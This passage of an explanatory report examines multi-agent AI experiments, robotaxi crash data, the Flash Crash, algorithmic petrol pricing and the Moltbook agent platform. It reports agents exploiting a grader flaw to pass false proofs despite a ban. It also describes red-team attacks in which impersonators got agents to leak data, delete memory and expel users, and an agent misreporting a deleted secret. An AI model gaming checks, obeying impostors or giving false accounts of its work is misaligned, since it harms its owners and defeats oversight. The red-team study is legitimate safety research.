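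*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the experiment. The agents had a public notice board, private messages and a shared library that published every proof the automatic grader accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and said that the organisers would detect it and give no credit for it. In the first 57 minutes, the group solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that made the grader accept false proofs. Other agents found these proofs in the library and copied the method, and within 27 minutes the grader had accepted false proofs for all 34 remaining problems.

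| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the rule |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working without noticing |

Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw, 24 refused to use it. But a small minority decided the outcome, because a false proof took far less work than a real one. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, each problem also closed permanently to the other agents once the grader accepted an answer. An honest agent could therefore work on a problem for an hour and lose it to an agent that had submitted a false proof after a minute.

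Some of the converts changed their behaviour after seeing cheating go unpunished. One wrote that the warning now looked like a bluff. The threat lost its effect once others saw that nobody carried it out, as with the car that always stops for pedestrians.

The whistleblowers warned other agents, posted public complaints, filed bug reports and proposed repairs to the grader. One started a boycott. Another confirmed that the flaw worked, refused to use it, published a warning and quit. None of this stopped the cheating. The complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run, and the agents could not remove false proofs or penalise those who submitted them.

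tbreak, a technology site, reports that all the agents had the same underlying model and core instructions, with randomly assigned mathematical specialities. Copies of one model can therefore behave very differently once they have seen different things. This qualifies the results on similar choices, where the agents had seen almost nothing before they chose. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, though the timings above come from a single one.

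Paglieri and colleagues argue against relying on better graders alone, because agents will find flaws faster than people can fix them. The Indian Express quotes their proposal for penalties that increase with repeated offences, rules the agents help make, and communication channels that humans monitor. They also warn that cutting off communication would push agents into hidden channels, as has happened elsewhere. The whistleblowers could detect the fraud only because the library was open to everyone.

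The experiment is good evidence for this account of what went wrong, but only weak evidence for the remedy. It included no group with penalties and no group without a library, so it can't show which would have done better. The power to punish can also be misused. For example, if agents could delete each other's proofs, a malicious agent could delete correct ones.

### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

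An experiment with hostile people suggests this concern is realistic. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break six agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, access to group chats, files that served as its memory, and extensive control over its own virtual computer.

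The study presents eleven main cases and five attempts that failed. Ten of the main cases show something going wrong. In the other, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and they worked out why the method failed on Mira's computer. One case, about a false accusation, took place after the two weeks ended.

Many of the failures involved authority. The agents carried out most harmless-looking requests from people who were not their owners, and one gave a researcher a list of 124 emails. Jarvis refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly but later disclosed it, along with bank and medical details. The details were fictional and planted for the test. A researcher posing as Ash's owner got the agent to delete its memory files and hand over control. Another persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could later change. Ash then removed innocent people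 from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. In the case that occurred after the two weeks, an impostor got Ash to email its contacts an invented accusation against a named person.

In other cases, the agents' reactions were out of proportion. Asked to keep a researcher's secret, Ash disabled its own email program and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still read the message on the email provider's website. An owner who relied on Ash's report would have been misled. Ash had also published researchers' names without their consent. One of them complained and rejected every apology until Ash agreed to leave the server. The owner reversed this with a single message.

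One failure involved no attacker. When Quinn answered questions on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong publisher, the model provider's system repeatedly cut the answers off with an unexplained error. The provider was therefore another actor affecting the outcome, though it took no part in the conversation and the owner could not predict when it would intervene.

The agents also resisted some attacks. They refused to forge the sender of an email, alter stored emails or pass on a malicious message to other agents. One researcher tried more than 14 variations of a fake administrator command to get restricted technical information, and none worked. When a researcher asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file, Mira agreed, but Doug refused and later warned Mira that the requests followed a suspicious pattern. The two then settled on a more cautious policy, which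 shows that messages between agents can spread caution as well as harm.

These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for what could go wrong, not how often, and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Repeated attempts make even a low success rate dangerous. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and twenty people each try it once independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. The cases also don't show which model was safer, because the researchers tried different things on different agents.

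The study is better evidence about agents that people provoke than about agents left alone, because people started most of the actions and the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run. In one early incident, two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation, and the owner shut one of them down in a panic. A user turned out to have been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then set up such a conversation on purpose, and it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

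Better engineering could fix some of the weaknesses, for example by checking an owner's identity without relying on a displayed name. Shapira and colleagues think others are more fundamental. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as parts of the same stream of text, and can't reliably tell which parts carry authority. A more capable model may detect more attacks, but it still processes the instructions and the email in the same way.

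Adding a second agent as a check may not help much either. One researcher wrote to Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, and each took the other's rejection as confirmation. They then checked by asking the account that the researcher had said was stolen. They happened to be right, but an impostor controlling that account would have given the same answer, and both would have believed it.

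## What records of driverless cars among people show

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, share the road with people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. US companies must report crashes involving such cars to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and these reports are the best public evidence of how people and robotaxis interact. Their main weakness is that they leave out near misses, such as when a pedestrian steps out and the car brakes in time.

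### Who hits whom

The best independent comparison with human drivers so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Companies have to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the description of each crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent of the crashes. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo cars without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

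Waymo's own, larger comparison covers all 271.3 million miles. The company estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash.

| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
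| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, but would make up about a sixth with human drivers. In most of them, the Waymo is probably the car that gets hit. In the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice, and other drivers hit a Waymo from behind 13 times. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit a vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit them from behind 40 per cent less often, but with so few crashes the true figure could be anywhere from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. These results are consistent with better software improving the car's own driving but having less influence on other drivers.

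Another possible explanation is that robotaxis brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of this in reports from all US operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Jang argues that sudden braking doesn't explain this, because automated cars were stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars in the same position. This is weak evidence, because a car that brakes suddenly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it.

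The difference is clearer in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. The automated car was stationary in 65 per cent of these crashes, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven cars. Other drivers may misjudge the gap, or robotaxis may stop where a person wouldn't. The newsletter Understanding AI examined 45 Waymo crashes over six months that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 24 of them the Waymo wasn't moving, and in another 7 a vehicle hit it from behind.

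### How much depends on the comparison

In September 2026 Waymo called its safety data "unequivocal". Its cars do seem to crash less often than human drivers, but how much less depends on which human drivers they are compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo calculates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use a figure of 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for injury crashes never reported to the police, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues count only reported crashes, across an urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90 per cent lower than the human rate by the company's method and 76 per cent lower by theirs. For all reportable crashes, with or without injuries, they find a reduction of only 35 per cent there.

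The cars also drive selected routes. They didn't use freeways during the years Teoh and colleagues studied, so the researchers excluded freeways for human drivers too. But 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. The researchers couldn't correct for this because they had no figures for how far each group drove on such roads. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries without making the interaction any safer. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone.

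Some reasonable definitions of crashes leave out interactions between road users. Teoh and colleagues count a crash as involving a pedestrian only if a vehicle touches one. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police records also leave out cars that weren't touched. If a Waymo brakes for someone who steps out and the car behind runs into it, the crash counts as a rear-end crash, not a pedestrian crash. The crash isn't counted if the car behind swerves and hits a bus instead.

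Companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to determine from the descriptions who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car hit the other party, but the model's answer matched in only 7. Some of the mismatches may be the model's errors. But the descriptions also omit information. Of 512 descriptions of crashes where the report named a police agency elsewhere, at least 237 never mentioned the police.

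### Awkwardness, exploitation and attacks

Many difficult encounters involve no bad intent. A newspaper report excerpted on Human Progress describes a rider whose Waymo waited for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. A human driver would probably have gone round, perhaps by crossing a line against the written rules. Waymo's head of product management similarly said that traffic rules can conflict, according to Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans*. Pedestrians also vary in how cautious they are. Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026), in *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, sorted virtual-reality crossings in Toronto and Newcastle into profiles that ranged from risk-accepting to highly cautious.

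Exploitation of driverless cars is harder to find in crash reports because the car usually yields and no crash occurs. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi and makes it brake saves a few seconds, and no one files a report. Waymo could probably count such cases using its cars' cameras, but the safety figures it publishes cover only collisions.

Some behaviour falls between exploitation and malice. Fortune (2026) reports that a prankster got 50 Waymos ordered to the same San Francisco street. That is about one in twenty of Waymo's cars in the city at the end of 2025, and each car was only doing what a customer had asked. Protesters could disable a robotaxi just by putting traffic cones on its bonnet, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*.

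Other attacks are plainly malicious. The crowd in the Popular Science report burned a Waymo in February 2024. Later that year, prosecutors charged a man with 17 counts of vandalism for allegedly slashing robotaxis' tyres over three days, according to OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024). These cases don't provide a rate of attacks per trip, and an average rate would be of limited use because one person can carry out many attacks in a few days.

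Attackers can also exploit a driverless car's caution to trap its passengers. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, attributes the trapping to cautious programming that kept the car from driving away. The AI Incident Database lists a San Francisco Chronicle report from the same year about a rider who was inside while vandals smashed the car. Letting cars push past people who seem hostile would be dangerous, because the software could mistake a confused pedestrian for an attacker. A remote operator could better judge who is hostile, if one were free to answer.

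### Do people take more risks around driverless cars?

The crossing game predicts that pedestrians will step out more often once they are sure a car will stop. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries doesn't test this prediction, which is about how often people make the car yield. A good car could yield thousands of times without a crash. If people stepped out twice as often in front of robotaxis, but each time a robotaxi was a twentieth as likely as a human driver to injure them, injuries would still fall by 90 per cent.

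Surveys mostly support the prediction. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2022 Australian study in which 493 people reported a significantly higher intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers, and thought that doing so was less dangerous. But people face no danger when answering a questionnaire, so they may say they would take risks that they would avoid on the road.

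Virtual reality studies get closer to real behaviour, but their results are mixed. Al-Haideri and colleagues found more high-urgency crossings in Newcastle when all the cars were automated than when people drove them all. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), 54 people crossed more cautiously around automated trucks and felt more at risk. Both results could be right, because people may trust software to stop a car but not a truck. Even the cautious pedestrians faced an extra danger because the truck hid vehicles in the far lane.

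The experiment by Soni and Fox used a real vehicle, but participants were told that it might try to pass in front of them, as a human driver might. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how people treat a car that they expect to yield every time.

Recordings of real crossings would be the best test of the crossing game. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) uses such recordings to study how pedestrians change speed from moment to moment as an automated car approaches. To test the game, researchers would also need to record human drivers on the same streets and count the people who decided to wait.

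The effect of familiarity is even less certain. *Wait or cross?* also summarises a 2024 Chinese survey in which people with more trust in automated cars were more willing to cross in front of them. If experience builds trust, people should become bolder as robotaxis become common. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether anyone changed. A better test would film the same crossings for several years, starting before the robotaxis arrive. It would also have to allow for changes in how the cars drive, since the way Waymo's cars drive has changed.

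### A more assertive driving style

SFist (2025) reported that by June 2025, Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared it. That December, The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described a Waymo that reportedly slowed at an intersection but didn't fully stop. In a radio interview about that article, WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the host mentioned abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco.

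This fits the freezing robot problem, but it isn't good evidence that people were exploiting the cars. A cautious car can get stuck behind a furniture van even if everyone around it is polite. Most of the reported changes also concern taking gaps and shortening waits. In Soni and Fox's model, a small risk that the car won't yield deters people. Rolling forward behind a pedestrian who has almost finished crossing saves a second or two but doesn't create that risk, because someone who steps out in front of a Waymo can still expect it to stop.

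The new driving style's effect on safety is hard to isolate. Waymo drove more than four-fifths of its 271.3 million miles after 2024, so a large rise in crashes under the new style would probably show in the total, but a small one might not. Waymo publishes the report number of each crash it counts, which would help outside researchers compare the types of crash before and after the change.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that allegedly passed stopped school buses, and schools in Austin reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit. Google, whose parent company owns Waymo, said a software update could fix the problem. It isn't clear that the more assertive driving style was to blame. Teoh and colleagues mention a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Opening an investigation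 doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong.

Cruise stopped its driverless operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Another vehicle had hit her and thrown her into the car's path. In 2024, NHTSA announced a settlement with Cruise over the company's failure to report the crash fully. Research based on company reports depends on those reports being complete.

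### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune (2025) describes videos of some stopped short of intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

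The cars were programmed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that its choice was safe. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution when it first put cars on the road, and they had worked during smaller outages.

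A precaution that works for a small or scattered problem can fail in a large one. Suppose each of 1,000 cars independently needs help 1 per cent of the time. About ten need it at any moment, and more than 20 need it only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so enough staff to help 20 cars at once would seem ample. But a power cut gives hundreds of identical cars the same reason to request help, so their requests are no longer independent. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 20 arrive each minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next car to request help will wait 30 minutes.

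Some of the waiting robotaxis then blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Staff might therefore have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. Axios reports that cellular networks failed too, which could have cut cars off from remote help. Waymo doesn't mention this in its account, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to lost connections.

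Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is more than the whole fleet, so the figure probably counts stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because cars also stalled in traffic lanes away from intersections.

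People had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 instances. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over. It then began sending all its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. At a hearing in March 2026, it also reported more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The software update should reduce requests in the next power cut. But every car gets the same update, so they will all share any mistake in it, and a different emergency could make them all stop for a new reason. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts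 Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

Outsiders don't yet have the figures to judge this themselves. In January, Waymo wouldn't say how many of its cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, it declined to disclose how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many cars there are for each remote operator, or when it would be able to respond faster.

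## What records of markets and online platforms show

Financial exchanges record every order and trade, whereas Waymo publishes little about how its cars interact with people when no crash occurs. Many trading firms also use programs that make decisions and react to each other within thousandths of a second. Market records are therefore a good place to test whether complete data can show which actor caused an outcome.

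### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, though no news explained either movement. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff of the US futures and share regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the start of the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $55,000.

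Traders were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 pm, the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company, which officials later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts to protect its shareholdings. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using human traders and programs that took account of price.

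A rule like this can feed on its own effects. Suppose other trading amounts to *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute because buyers resell it. If *V* is the total number of contracts traded in a minute, then

$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,m\,V_t.$$

If *m* is 5, the total settles at about 1.8 times *B*. If *m* is above 11, the total keeps growing and the program sells faster and faster, even if nobody new wants to buy.

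The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much. According to the report by CFTC and SEC staff, these traders built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. With few other buyers left, they began passing contracts to each other like a "hot potato". In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The fund's program reacted to the rising volume by selling faster.

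By 2:45:28, unfilled buy orders had fallen below 1 per cent of their level that morning, and an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. Trading restarted with an auction, and prices steadied and then rose.

The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes after it. It sold about two and a half times as fast after the pause, yet prices rose. The size and speed of a sale are therefore not enough to predict its effect, which depends at least as much on how many others are willing to buy at that moment.

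The worst disruption in the market for individual shares came after the pause. Many firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. Staff then had to consider whether the prices were errors and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Stopping was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped together that some shares had almost no buyers. Similarly, identical robotaxis all sent requests for help at once during the San Francisco power cut.

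Some sales then went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to trade at. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent and were back near $40 within four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40.

### Fast traders and missing buyers

Many commentators blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined these traders' behaviour using records that identified the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They sorted over 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and how much it held. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based on the three days before the crash. If they had used the day of the crash, a high-frequency trader who panicked and kept a large holding might have ended up in another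 category.

Of about 24 quantities describing how the fast traders' holdings changed with prices from second to second, only one differed significantly while prices were falling, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. Slower traders who also made their living by buying and reselling did change their pattern. The fast traders seem to have followed much the same policy as on a calm day, but with a very different result. Testing a trading program in a calm market would therefore have been a poor guide to its effect on 6 May. However, prices fell for less than 14 minutes, so this analysis could have missed a modest change in the fast traders' behaviour.

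Fast traders couldn't have absorbed the selling. While prices fell, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold over 80,000 futures contracts net, and those who wanted to increase them bought only about 50,000. Fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or 6,000 together with slower intermediaries. Most of the remaining 30,000 went to other traders, many of whom probably sold shares at the same time to offset their purchases, which carried the fall from futures into shares.

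The exchange, CME, disputed the emphasis on the fund. In a response quoted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini trading and less than 9 per cent of trading during the sale. These percentages make the sale look smaller than it was, because total trading counts the same contracts each time they change hands. By the regulators' figures, the fund accounted for over two-fifths of investors' net selling while prices fell. But other investors sold the rest, and CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

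A 2014 version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues took a firmer view of the fast traders, concluding that they didn't cause the crash but made it worse. On ordinary days they made about 34 per cent of purchases at a seller's asking price, but 58 per cent of such purchases among the last 100 contracts sold before that price rose. Their sales followed the same pattern before a fall. Taking the last orders at a price speeds up a movement that has already begun, which does little harm in a calm market but can be costly when buyers are scarce.

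The 2014 version also recommended short trading pauses, because a pause gives everyone time to place orders instead of racing to trade first. The timing of the recovery on 6 May supports this, but the pause wasn't the only change. In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the same index, ran up to 90 seconds late as prices fell. The recovery began right after the late reports were first labelled as delayed. Traders may have stayed away because they distrusted the prices they saw, and returned once they knew which were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and heavy trading may simply have caused the delays.

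### The trader who placed false orders

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*. Spoofers place orders they intend to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. False sell orders can push the price down, which lets the spoofer buy more cheaply. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's program kept close to $200 million of pressure on the price for over two hours before the steepest fall.

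The CFTC (2016) announced that Sarao had admitted manipulating the E-mini market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The court order, as Hedgeweek describes it, found that his program's orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all waiting sell orders. The program modified them more than 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts were traded.

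Regulators missed the spoofing in 2010. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, said that investigators had every order from the exchange but didn't look for spoofing, according to Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015).

It is less clear how much difference Sarao made. By early afternoon, the market had more than twice as many waiting orders to sell as to buy, according to the criminal complaint reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*. Removing his 20 to 29 per cent of the sell orders would reduce a ratio of 2 to between 1.4 and 1.6, so sell orders would still have outnumbered buy orders, but by less.

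Aldrich and colleagues tested whether false orders like Sarao's move prices. They used the full set of visible orders, timed to the millisecond, whereas most earlier researchers had used only completed trades. The excess of sell orders grew in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the current one. On the days they studied, an excess like this had little or no relationship to later prices. They concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, and that he couldn't have foreseen it. Their simulation suggests that the fund's sale and the unsettled market could have caused the crash on their own.

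These tests have the same weakness as a test of fast traders on a calm day, because an excess of distant sell orders may have no effect on most days but still matter when buyers are close to leaving. Aldrich and colleagues accept that later analysis couldn't rule out the possibility that some programs watched for such orders and, by reacting to them, helped drive slower traders out of the market.

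FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that Sarao's spoofing didn't cause the crash, because he spoofed habitually. This is a good argument that spoofing wasn't the whole explanation, but it could still have contributed, because a habit can be harmless until conditions change. The same reasoning would imply that the fund's sale didn't cause the crash either, since traders had made two other E-mini sales at least as large in the previous year.

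The timing is also inconclusive. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40 pm New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. Removing sell orders should have helped prices, if anything, but buyers whom the orders had already scared off might not have come back within a minute. The evidence that the fund's sale in a thin market caused the fall is much stronger than the evidence that spoofing did, though spoofing may have made the market slightly more fragile.

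The amount of harm an actor does is a poor guide to whether it was malicious. Sarao was malicious towards the traders he misled, because he profited from their mistakes, but he didn't need the market to collapse. The high-frequency traders were only self-interested, and they broke no rule by reselling what they had just bought. Their reselling directly added to the trading volume that the fund's program used to set its pace of selling, while Sarao's effect remains in doubt.

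A list of orders is not a much better guide to intent, because honest traders also cancel orders when prices move. Proving intent took evidence from outside the market data and, in the end, a confession. But the confession doesn't establish what would have happened without the false orders. Regulators can sometimes choose safeguards that don't depend on motive. A trading pause works the same way whether the selling comes from a fraudster or a pension fund. Even a perfectly enforced ban on spoofing would not have stopped the fund's program.

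### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The Flash Crash happened once, so nobody can compare it with similar afternoons on which the fund didn't sell. Germany's petrol market has thousands of stations, only some of which started using pricing software. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority, and drivers and rivals can see the changes almost at once.

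Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how many times a day each station changed its prices, the average size of those changes, and how quickly the station responded to a rival. For each measure, they tested every possible date to find the one where behaviour before and after differed most. They counted a station as having adopted the software if at least two measures shifted at about the same time.

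Requiring shifts in at least two of the three measures reduces false alarms. Suppose each measure shifts for some reason unrelated to software at one station in ten. If these shifts were independent, two or more would occur together at only about 3 per cent of stations. But a new manager might change all three at once, and the method would then wrongly classify the station as using software.

Stations may also have bought the software because their profits were already changing. To address this, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. Head office often makes the decision to adopt, and conditions on one street have little effect on it. The method works if the brand's decision affects a station's profits only through the software, so it fails if head office introduced a new pricing strategy or loyalty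 card at the same time.

Adoption raised profit margins by about 9 per cent on average at stations with a competitor nearby, but not at stations without one. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted, but rose by about 28 per cent when both did. The rise took about a year to appear. These percentages apply to the margin rather than the pump price, so a 28 per cent rise on a margin of 8 cents a litre adds a little over 2 cents.

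Stations without competitors did not gain from the software. They should have gained if it had only predicted demand better, so this is good evidence that the software changed how stations competed. The delay would also fit programs that slowly learned to keep prices high, as Q-learning programs do in simulations.

But the programs may not have learned to collude. A station that cuts its price gains customers only until its rival matches the cut. The cut may be profitable if a human manager takes five hours to respond, but hardly at all if software responds in ten minutes. If only one station has the software, it can still profit by undercutting its slower rival, so prices stay low, but once both have it, neither gains much from a cut. This would produce the same pattern in two-station areas without collusion, though it explains the delay less well, unless managers took a year to notice that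 price cuts no longer worked.

The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include the programs themselves. If two stations bought software from the same supplier, a shared design might also have kept their prices aligned. Agents built on language models have matched rivals' prices in experiments, but petrol stations in 2017 used different software.

A harder problem is that the study infers adoption from pricing behaviour. The end of a local price war could make price changes smaller and less frequent while also raising margins, so a station could look as if it had adopted the software and profited from it. Relying on the brand's other stations reduces this risk, unless the whole brand decided to stop fighting price wars. The study is still the best evidence from a real market that pricing software can weaken competition, but it is much weaker evidence for any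 particular explanation of how this happens.

### Moltbook and its owners

On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, every post is public, but it is often unclear who was behind it. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities, as people do on Reddit. A person sets up each agent with software called OpenClaw and writes its instructions.

The number of agents depends on what one counts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, report more than 1.5 million registered accounts, but only 184,909 of them posted or commented between 27 January and 6 October. They also cite the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. The platform had no way to check whether an account acted on its own, and it did not stop scripts from registering accounts in bulk.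 Sybil attacks exploit this weakness, although many owners may have had no harmful purpose.

The number of weekly active accounts peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90 per cent. By October, only a few dozen new accounts a day were starting to post or comment. The remaining accounts still produced about 10,000 posts and tens of thousands of comments a day.

The network looks fragile. Excluding the five communities that every new agent joins, a few communities receive most of the posts, so losing those few would remove much of the activity. There are also far fewer owners than accounts, and when an owner loses interest, all of their accounts go inactive. An agent that stops posting has probably been switched off, but its last post doesn't show whether it was.

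The agents' activity on Moltbook resembles that of people in many respects. De Marzo and colleagues found that most posts attract little attention and a few attract a great deal. New comments on a post become rarer as it ages, much as on Twitter, and most discussions end within hours. Voting differs in that a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but about six times as many on Moltbook, even after allowing for the post's age and its author's standing.

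Conversations are also shallow. In larger discussions, the longest chain of replies is typically three comments, regardless of the total number of comments. These findings on the shape of discussions exclude posts with 100 or more comments, which make up 0.5 per cent of posts but attract about 62 per cent of all comments. The busiest conversations, where influence would seem most likely, may look quite different.

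### Do the agents influence each other?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, argue that the AI agents on the platform they studied mostly don't influence one another. The agents reply to each other constantly, but what an agent writes barely changes in response to votes or to the accounts it talks with. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". They also found no accounts with lasting influence and no shared memory of who had been influential. The agents sometimes referred to influential figures who didn't exist.

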